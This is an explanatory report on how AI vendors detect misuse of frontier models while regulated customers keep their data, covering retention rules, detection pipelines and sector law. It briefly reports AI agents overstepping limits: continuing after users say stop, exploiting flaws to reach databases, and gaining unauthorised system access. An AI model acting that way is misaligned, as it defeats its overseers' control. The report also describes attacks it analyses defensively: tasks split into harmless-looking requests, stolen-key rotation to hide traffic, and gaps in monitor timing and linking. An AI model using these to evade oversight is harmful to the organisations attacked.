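# Vendor-run misuse safeguards for frontier AI models in regulated industries

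## What vendor-run misuse safeguards are and why they changed in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies that develop these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep them on servers and sell access. The vendor is the company that sells this access. Its misuse safeguards are the systems that monitor for dangerous use and can refuse a request or close an account. The customer is the organisation that buys access, such as a bank, hospital, law firm or government department. The customer's users are its employees, the software agents that act for them and sometimes its own clients.

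Customers in regulated industries have often bought access on the condition that the vendor keep none of their text. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting that condition for its strongest models because it wanted a month of stored records to search for misuse. Customers objected, and OpenAI offered a different arrangement. By the end of November both vendors had a service in which their software searches for misuse while the customer holds the records, or at least the keys to them.

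### How a request reaches the model

An organisation can buy access to a model directly from the vendor, through a cloud provider, or as part of another company's product. A hospital that buys directly either gives its staff the vendor's app or connects its own software to the vendor's API, the channel through which one program calls another. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud may prefer Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon hosts and resells Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Google and Microsoft have similar offerings. A financial analyst may use Claude through another company's product without dealing with Anthropic. Rogo, which serves financial institutions, and the data company Snowflake both supplied statements for Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* about bringing Anthropic's models to their clients.

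Whichever way the customer buys, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) stay on servers run by the vendor or the cloud provider. Every prompt and response passes through those servers, so whoever operates them can score the prompt before the model answers, withhold the answer, log both or cut off the account. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider itself operates Anthropic's newest safeguards, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

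These safeguards don't work once somebody has downloaded the model's weights. The model then runs on the downloader's own machines, so the developer doesn't receive the traffic and has no account to suspend. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps its patients' data from the developer, but it has no misuse detection except what it builds or buys.

### The basic terms

Misuse here means using a model for serious harm, such as a cyberattack, weapons development or fraud. The misuser may be a customer's own user or an outsider with stolen credentials. For example, a thief could log in with a bank clerk's password and have the model write malware through the bank's account. Misuse here does not include a clerk breaking the bank's rules by pasting a client list into a chatbot, which is a separate problem that requires different tools.

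A classifier is an automated system that scores prompts and responses for signs of misuse. In a hospital, it should allow a pharmacist's question about the lethal dose of a heart drug and block a request for instructions on making a nerve agent. It doesn't need stored records to judge a single exchange, so vendors can run classifiers even for customers whose text they do not keep.

If the vendor keeps a record for this purpose, it goes into an abuse monitoring log. OpenAI creates these logs by default for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's results. So if a bank analyst asks for a summary of a confidential loan file, the vendor may keep the file's contents for a month.

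In human review, a person opens such a record to decide whether the classifier was right to flag it. If the classifier flags the pharmacist's question, the reviewer who clears it will also read whatever the pharmacist wrote about the patient.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor does not store prompts and responses after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. A hospital with ZDR can have a model draft a discharge letter without the vendor keeping a copy. The model and the classifiers still process the letter, because ZDR only limits what the vendor stores afterwards.

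Vendors also keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and may store text where the law requires it or where it needs the text to combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes, US law requires it to report them. Some functions don't qualify for ZDR. For example, files that a customer uploads to OpenAI's separate file store remain there until somebody deletes them. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

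A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. Microsoft encrypts the data stored by its Azure OpenAI service with a Microsoft-managed key by default, but customers can use their own key instead. If a bank withdraws its key, the stored records become unreadable to everyone who relied on the key and to any detection software the vendor was running on them.

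### How they differ from a customer's own guardrails

Many organisations already buy products that inspect what their staff type into AI systems. These products are easy to confuse with the vendor's safeguards. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) describes inference hooks, a feature Anthropic released in August. It lets a customer's security team examine every prompt, and every call the model makes to an outside tool, before Claude processes them. It works with products from security firms such as Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler.

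The customer writes the rules for a product of that kind, mostly to keep its own secrets from getting out. A hospital might use one to catch a nurse who is about to paste a ward's patient list into a prompt. The vendor's safeguards follow rules set by the vendor and protect other people from what the model can do. A customer that wants the strongest models cannot simply decline them. This difference matters most where the customer's own controls have failed, or where the customer is itself the wrongdoer and is unlikely to install a tool that would catch it.

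Anthropic's new service sends its alerts to the customer's security team, which may well read them on the same screen as warnings from the customer's own guardrails.

### The June retention rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, both for Mythos-class models and for any later model it judged similar. The Mythos class was a new capability tier that began with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. These are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology, which allowed Anthropic to offer it more broadly.

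Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and of businesses that used its ordinary chat product. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, which had arranged for the vendor to keep nothing. They could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention only in the workspaces where they wanted the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, they had to set up a separate subscription. Records stayed in Amazon's environment if customers used Bedrock, but Anthropic handled them itself if customers used Claude Platform on AWS.

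Anthropic tried to make this tolerable. Its employees could open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations using tools that prevented copying or export, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the conversations after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise.

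### What each side had to say

Vendors argue that an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the two conversations.

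In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This makes the company's sincerity easy to believe, but it is much weaker evidence of how many attacks the company would catch by storing records for a month.

Customers object to who holds the records and who reads them. A bank or hospital that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its own clients, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Some of the material is also restricted to particular people. Anthropic says customers raised concerns such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. For these customers, the June protections did not solve the problem, because Anthropic's reviewers were still outsiders, however carefully it chose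 and supervised them.

By this account, customers did not object to monitoring itself. Banks have long monitored their own staff for insider risk, and Anthropic says customers saw the value of having a person check an alert, provided that person was one of their own. Much of the public record of these objections comes from Anthropic's announcement of the remedy, which included many approving statements from customers, so it calls for some caution. Writing more bluntly in the trade press, Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described pushback from enterprises that found it difficult to use the best models with sensitive information.

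The vendors may be right that they need records, and the customers may also be right that they cannot hand them over. The remaining question is whether the vendor's software can search records that the vendor's staff never hold or read.

### August to November: two replacements

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to its staff. OpenAI was the first vendor to say publicly that it could do this. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. It does not name Anthropic, but the reference is clear. Under PSP, customers could hold the content on infrastructure they controlled, and OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted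 with the customer's keys. PSP was then being tested with early customers, and OpenAI had published no technical detail.

Thirteen days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), together with the new models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Automated systems would search records held in the customer's cloud account and send alerts to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. Until the service was ready, eligible customers would get ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Wells Fargo said in a statement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

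Work on EFS began too early for the project to have started as a response to OpenAI, though competition may have hurried the announcement. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had settled who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers in all.

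Anthropic's customers must still store data that its systems can monitor, as The Stack pointed out. They gained control over where that data is stored and who can open it. Some headlines overstated this change by saying Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement.

OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper alongside it. By November, its developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an available control, referred readers to the white paper and required customers to set up their own storage. A bank's lawyers would want to know that, under the same documentation, OpenAI may, with written notice, make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers and then keep those customers' content, encrypted, on its own infrastructure. Even then, no person may review that content unless the law requires it.

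Anthropic's service, EFS, opened to customers generally in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, Kovacs (2026) described EFS as a public beta in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It was available to customers who bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google. Pogorelec reported that customers on Microsoft Foundry were still waiting, although the September announcement had promised to support that platform too.

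The June rule still applies to everyone else. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an organisation with ZDR that has received no notice of eligibility must accept 30 days of retention to use these models. The wording has also changed since June. Human reviewers can now access a conversation flagged for "potential harm", whereas the earlier text required potential serious harm. Anthropic can also keep a record beyond the 30 days on the basis of an automated flag alone, whereas the earlier text referred to a safety investigation. A small hospital outside the eligible group therefore faces terms that allow slightly more review and retention than those that larger institutions found unacceptable in the summer.

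## What has to be detected: misuse within one request and across many

How much a vendor gains by examining many requests together depends on the kind of misuse. A bank or hospital has four kinds to consider: misuse by a malicious insider, misuse by a thief with stolen credentials, an attack split into harmless-looking requests, and an AI agent doing more than its user authorised.

### Four cases

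A malicious insider has a valid account and a harmful purpose. If a laboratory technician asks for help making a nerve agent, a classifier can catch the misuse from that single request, because no part of the technician's job could justify it. Most insider requests, however, could have a legitimate purpose. A bank's security tester and a colleague planning to rob the bank may ask how to get past the same login system in the same words. Reviewing a month of their requests would help somewhat, since the thief may keep returning to one target while the tester moves on. But the main difference is whether the bank assigned the work, and the vendor doesn't have the bank's staffing records.

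Misuse of stolen credentials is even harder to detect from the text of a request. A program identifies itself to the vendor with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it, so a thief's request looks as if it came from the bank. The pattern of requests may change, though, for example in volume, hours or subject matter. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes comparing signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with an account's typical use.

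A careful thief can make that comparison less effective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who ran attacks for about three weeks on a key stolen from one of their victims. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The thieves took these keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. This is especially bad for a regulated firm, because the attacks will appear in the vendor's records as the firm's own.

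In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that don't reveal its purpose individually. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Fraud can work the same way. People applying for remote jobs under false identities have used models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do. A classifier that scores such requests one at a time has little evidence of misuse. Reviewing them together helps, though perhaps less than one would hope, since many harmless people ask about ammunition and fireworks.

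An agent can exceed its instructions even when its user has done nothing wrong. This isn't strictly misuse, but both vendors want to detect it. OpenAI mentions agents that keep acting after the user tells them to stop, and Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

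A check on one request can catch a flagrantly dangerous action by an agent. It can sometimes also catch an agent ignoring the user's order to stop, because programs that use an API usually resend the conversation so far with each new request. That context is lost when the agent starts a new session or hands part of the job to another agent, which receives only its own instructions.

### Two documented campaigns

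Anthropic has published accounts of two large campaigns in which attackers divided their work like this. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

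The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents, so that each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The software tracked the campaign across sessions over several days. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

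Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection, but does not say which signal revealed it or how long the group had been active by then. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

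The September 2026 report describes a campaign against roughly 50 organisations in fields including healthcare, finance, energy and government. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped.

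They took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also ran a research programme that found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it does not say how it first noticed them.

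Both accounts come from the company that sells the safeguards, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. They are still good evidence that attackers spread their work over many sessions, but weaker evidence for the June retention rule. That rule covers the Mythos class, and all the cases in the September report involved Anthropic's less capable models, except one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes this to the extra cyber safeguards on the Mythos class. Anthropic also doesn't say that any of the attackers used an account with ZDR, so the cases don't show that detection would have failed without a month of stored text.

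### From one request to an alert

A typical detection system works in stages. Suppose a thief uses a bank clerk's stolen login to prepare an attack on another company.

A fast classifier first scores every request. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of harm. They have to use little compute because together they process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models take in and produce. The thief's question about a weakness in a remote-access product gets a middling score because network engineers ask such questions every day.

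A stronger and slower model then examines the requests that scored above a low threshold. If one request in a hundred passes that threshold, the vendor can use a model that costs a hundred times as much per request as the classifier and only double its total screening bill. The stronger model can weigh the whole exchange and dismiss many of the classifier's false alarms, but it may well dismiss the thief's question too.

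Next the system links its findings by account and time. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation for computer use and potentially harmful cyber work. A model summarises each interaction, and a further analysis of the summaries checks for concerns about the account as a whole. Over two weeks, questions from the clerk's account have covered remote access, what security tools record and moving large files between networks. Each question is ordinary, but bank clerks don't usually ask any of them.

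Requests can be linked only if they have something stable in common. Brown and colleagues assume that the vendor can follow each user under one account or identifier, but acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. The arrangements of 2026 could make linking harder. If a thief divides the work between a bank's key and a hospital's, and each customer holds its own records, a system can connect the two parts only by carrying some signal from one customer to the other.

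Finally, the system issues an alert if the combined score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also produces more false alarms to investigate.

### What experiments have found

To measure how well divided attacks work, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused, and weak models got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. A small model without safeguards then broke each biology question into innocent-looking parts, sent the parts to a stronger model in up to twelve calls, and assembled an answer.

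GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Dividing the questions raised this to 45.3%, and to 50.6% after the researchers trained the small model to divide them better. The best conventional jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, reached 18.7%. The advantage of dividing questions was largest for models with strong safeguards. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, ordinary jailbreaks did better. The percentages are weak evidence about real weapons work, because the questions were multiple-choice and the models are now old, but these limits are unlikely to explain the difference between attacks.

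The parts were also much harder to classify than jailbreaks. Inside a small open model, the numerical representations of jailbreak prompts were close to those of the refused questions, while most of the parts had representations close to those of harmless biology questions. The more parts the attacker used, the more harmless they looked. Brown and colleagues conclude that defences should draw on a user's accumulated history, an approach they call promising.

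More recently, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. In others, the agent followed a prompt injection, a malicious instruction contained in something it retrieved, such as an email. Harmless transcripts served as controls.

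Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the divided tasks and 0.99 on the injections. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the injections. This matters for agents that exceed their instructions, because an innocent user's words won't reveal the harm and a monitor has to look at what the agent does.

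The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and its completion of the overall goal. Every monitor did poorly by this measure on divided tasks. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 71 correctly identifies the attack but comes too late to stop the data theft.

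Even the good scores probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A model simulated both the agents' replies and the output of their tools, and the researchers allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If one transcript in 10,000 were malicious, a monitor at that limit would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. Each transcript was also a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a monitor could link separate sessions and accounts, which the vendors say they need records to do.

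### How weak evidence adds up

A made-up example, for illustration only, shows why a history can be worth so much more than a single request. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and that a certain kind of suspicious request is three times likelier to come from a malicious account than from an honest one. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999, and each suspicious request multiplies them by three. After *n* such requests the odds are

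3ⁿ to 9,999.

One request gives odds of misuse of 3 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.03%, which is too low to justify suspending an account. After eight requests, the odds are 6,561 to 9,999, or about 40%, and a phone call is well worth making.

This multiplication assumes that one suspicious request doesn't make another more likely among honest accounts, or among malicious ones. Real requests come in bunches. An honest engineer who asks one question about a security flaw will probably ask several more that afternoon. If the first request triples the odds and each of the next seven raises them only by half, the eight multiply the odds by about 51 instead of 6,561, and the probability is about 0.5%. If the other seven follow automatically from the first, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.03%.

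Honest specialists can also limit how high the probability that an account belongs to an attacker can go. If 10 in every 10,000 accounts belong to security testers whose requests look exactly like an attacker's, and all other honest accounts behave as before, eight suspicious requests now give a probability of about 8%. Even a thousand could not raise it above 1 in 11, because there are ten testers for every attacker. More of these requests would not help tell the two apart, so the system needs a different kind of evidence, such as a statement from the customer that it employs a tester.

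The count of suspicious requests also has to allow for the account's total number of requests. If 1% of an honest account's requests look suspicious and 3% of a malicious one's do, then eight suspicious requests out of 800 are what honest use would produce. A bank that sends all its traffic through one key will quickly pass eight, even if all its use is honest.

### Does the content have to be stored?

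That arithmetic uses no text, and a system could do it with a few running numbers for each account, so keeping the prompts may not be necessary. Yet Anthropic maintains that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time", and OpenAI's service also works on stored customer content, although the customer holds the storage or the keys.

A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from one moment to the next, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia says the security industry has relied on derived indicators for a generation, and thinks the hard part is verifying what they show. Anthropic already keeps indicators of this kind, since it retains its classifiers' results even under zero data retention. It can also keep some text. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*,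 which covers Claude Code, allows the company to hold a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years.

For some attacks this would probably be enough. Anthropic gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one example of an attack that only shows up across requests. The attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until some version gets through. Counting refusals would reveal a lot of this, and so would short numerical fingerprints that match when two prompts are nearly the same. A simple request counter should also have flagged the 2025 espionage campaign, which sent several requests per second.

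Counters are much less useful against a patient attacker who divides the work well. If no single request earns a suspicious score, the running total stays near zero, and a rule that keeps only flagged sessions discards the evidence. Someone must also choose in advance what a counter counts, so investigators who discover a new technique in September can search for it in August's text but not in August's totals. The text is often the only way to tell whether eight questions belong to one honest project or are eight steps of an attack, which in the example above made the difference between 0.5% and 40%.

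Summaries are a plausible compromise, because they can record what a session was about even if nothing in it looked suspicious. There is some evidence that monitors don't need the full record. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when they received less material. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Giving monitors more history did not expose the task, but a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs did. For a law firm, however, a summary of a privileged memo may well be privileged too.

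A vendor could settle much of the question of what to store by running the same detector on full text, on summaries and on scores alone, then reporting how many known attacks each version caught at the same false-alarm rate. Neither company's announcement includes this comparison. The vendors are right that a system must store something, and probably right that scores alone would miss attacks split carefully across requests, but this does not show that it must store every prompt and response.

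The 30-day figure is less well supported. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets that period for all six Fable and Mythos models, but the company explains only why it wants to compare requests, not why a month is the right span. It may just be convention, as OpenAI also keeps ordinary API logs for up to 30 days. The published cases fit the figure loosely: three weeks of attacks on one stolen key would fall inside the window, and the activist's month would roughly fill it. But these are the attacks that Anthropic caught, and a company that searches a month of records will mostly catch attacks that become visible within a month.

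One could test the figure on old cases by hiding everything older than 7, 14 or 30 days from the detector and checking which campaigns it still found. A vendor might have reasonable grounds for not publishing the result. Known campaigns are few, nobody has a list of the ones that went unnoticed, and attackers could use a chart of detection against time to work out how slowly to operate. Anthropic's September announcement mentions a "rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give its length, possibly to avoid helping attackers in this way. Still, each extra day adds to the patient notes and loan files that a customer has to store and protect, and an outside auditor could review the test results without publishing them.

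## Which sectors are covered and what their rules demand

A customer's sector largely determines whether it can let a vendor store its prompts or let the vendor's staff read them. Few sector rules forbid a vendor from holding records. Most require a contract with particular terms, and some restrict who may see the information. EFS and PSP, the vendors' new services, help most with restrictions on who may see the information, because neither depends on the vendor's staff reading the records. The vendor's software still processes every prompt, so the customer still needs the contract.

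### Who the services are for

Anthropic says it developed EFS with customers in financial services, healthcare, manufacturing, telecom, law, retail and the public sector. It spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and to every US global systemically important bank, meaning one whose failure could damage the world's financial system.

There is much less evidence about which of these sectors use the service. The text of the September announcement names banks, card networks, the telecom company Comcast and several software suppliers, but no hospital, drug company or public body. Its customer statements predate the rollout. Stripe, the payments company, wrote about what EFS "will enable", while Wells Fargo described the service in the present tense, although it could not yet have been running it. When the public beta opened in November, Pogorelec quoted an engineer at Cisco who praised the design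 but did not describe Cisco's use of it. Large banks have probably gone furthest in adopting the service, since they did the most to shape it, but this is a guess.

OpenAI has not published a comparable list of sectors. It says its customers hold financial records, health data, business plans and proprietary research, and *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) links PSP to highly regulated industries. Companies in these industries are not automatically admitted to either service. OpenAI approves customers individually, and Anthropic warns on the sign-up page for *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that completing the form does not guarantee access.

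The banks negotiated partly through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), a non-profit in which large US financial and energy companies study threats to the infrastructure they share. This meant Anthropic didn't have to design a different service for each bank, and it gave the banks more bargaining power than any of them had alone.

ARC is an industry body, so its support is not a regulator's approval. That support is good evidence that security chiefs at some very large banks got most of what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the service suits a county hospital, which must follow different rules and may have nobody free to investigate alerts.

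### Finance: the restricted data

A bank's prompts can contain several kinds of protected information. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires US financial companies to safeguard their customers' personal financial details. A merger team's draft may reveal an unannounced takeover, and securities law requires brokers to have procedures to prevent misuse of such information.

Two other kinds of record are harder to share. When a US bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, and it may not reveal to outsiders that the report exists. Bank examiners' reports belong to the regulator, and a national bank may share one with a consultant only under a written contract that limits the consultant to using it for the bank's work.

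Banks already use outside software to prepare suspicious activity reports, so a supplier can process this material under the right contract. Showing it to a vendor's misuse reviewer is harder to justify, because the reviewer is checking for harm to other people, which serves the vendor's purpose rather than the bank's. A lawyer could argue that catching a thief who uses the bank's account also helps the bank, but a bank would rather not have to make that argument to its examiner. The bank mostly avoids this problem if only its own staff read flagged conversations.

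### Finance: the US guidance

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the main US guidance on banks' suppliers. Under this guidance, a bank should investigate a supplier before signing a contract, agree terms on matters such as data access, audits, subcontractors and notice of incidents, and keep checking the supplier afterwards. The bank remains responsible for the activities it outsources. In a separate request for information, the OCC (2025) counted AI among the essential services that other companies supply to banks.

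The agencies also have guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. In April 2026, they replaced the 2011 version with one that Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes as more proportionate and less prescriptive. The new version does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text or other content. According to Tyche Consulting, the 2023 supplier guidance still applies to models that a bank accesses through a vendor.

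This leaves a gap around the vendor's detection system. A bank would normally want evidence that a model monitoring its staff works, and Anthropic says its customers' concern about monitoring was whether the automated systems met their regulatory standards. But Anthropic's classifiers are generative models, so the model-risk guidance probably doesn't cover them. An opinion article in American Banker argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit generative AI, but that it was dangerous not to replace it. The article also said that the US Government Accountability Office had found the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule, and predicted that examiners would keep asking questions. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argued that banks still had to meet their duties even though regulators had signalled that AI was moving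 too fast for definitive guidance.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from a recent executive order's term for what most people call AI. The paper suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments might therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

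Two of the framework's suggestions apply directly to misuse logs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's data governance may cover the data that AI use creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data that goes in. The bank may also review privacy questions such as retention, deletion and vendor use whenever the model or provider changes. A bank that adopts EFS gains a new store of sensitive text, and an examiner could reasonably ask who governs it. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, though, and a bank can't formally show that it has complied.

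Most US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted to go further. In September they asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. A small bank may therefore face detailed questions about AI from its state examiner before any federal rule requires it to have answers.

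### Finance: the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers their digital suppliers regardless of the kind of data involved. Each contract must state where the supplier will process and store data and how the firm can recover it if the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving. Firms must keep a register of all their contracts with digital suppliers for their supervisors.

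DORA doesn't prohibit a vendor-held log. Moving the log into the bank's own cloud account makes the storage easier to describe and inspect, but the detection software still runs outside that account, and the bank may need the right to audit it too. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon operates the safeguards, the bank may be able to rely on its existing audit rights against Amazon. The bank also needs to check where its data is processed. OpenAI lets customers choose a region for stored content, but it may process metadata, usage statistics and information about individual users elsewhere.

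European supervisors directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that bought a model directly from either of those two would therefore have had to do more of the checking itself.

The UK's regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, has a similar purpose. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then require the supplier to test its resilience and report incidents. Designation gives the regulators direct access to the supplier but doesn't excuse a bank from its own duties. For important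 outsourcing, the PRA expects the bank to secure its data, obtain audit rights and plan an exit. Whether a vendor's employee may read a client's file still depends on confidentiality and contract, not on these rules.

### Health

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects information that identifies a patient and concerns the patient's health, care or payment for care. It applies to hospitals, most doctors, health insurers and the companies that handle this information for them, called business associates. A hospital must have a business associate agreement with an AI vendor before sending it patient data. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the data, requires it to protect the data and report breaches, and extends the same duties to its subcontractors.

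HIPAA therefore allows a vendor to keep logs, and even to read them, if the agreement permits it. For example, a hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can process patient data on eligible functions under two arrangements in which OpenAI retains content. In the first, OpenAI keeps the content in the encrypted storage that its staff normally may not read. In the second, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, its staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention for particular models, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

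These rules cover vendors even when the data they hold is encrypted. In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advised that a cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient data and has no key. So a hospital that keeps its misuse logs on Amazon's cloud, under its own key, needs an agreement with Amazon as well as one that covers the company running the model. But HIPAA's duty to notify patients of a breach applies only to unsecured information, so a hospital generally doesn't have to notify them if a thief takes properly encrypted records without the key.

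A hospital might still prefer a service that keeps outside reviewers away from its records. HIPAA generally limits use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose, with exceptions such as treatment, and a flagged conversation may contain most of a patient's chart. Some records, including those from federally assisted addiction treatment programmes, have stronger protection. But a vendor that tells a hospital HIPAA forbids outside review is overstating the law.

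Drug companies have a related problem with safety reports. When a company learns that a patient in the US has had a serious and unexpected reaction to one of its approved drugs, it generally has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must keep records of such cases for ten years. The company replaces the patient's name with a code in its report to the agency, but the doctor's original letter, which an employee might paste into a prompt to get a summary, can contain the name or enough detail to identify the patient.

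Drug companies already restrict this material to trained staff, so they have reason to keep it from a vendor's reviewers. The ten-year retention duty applies to the company's own safety records, and a misuse log that the system deletes after a month can't replace them, whoever holds the log.

### Law

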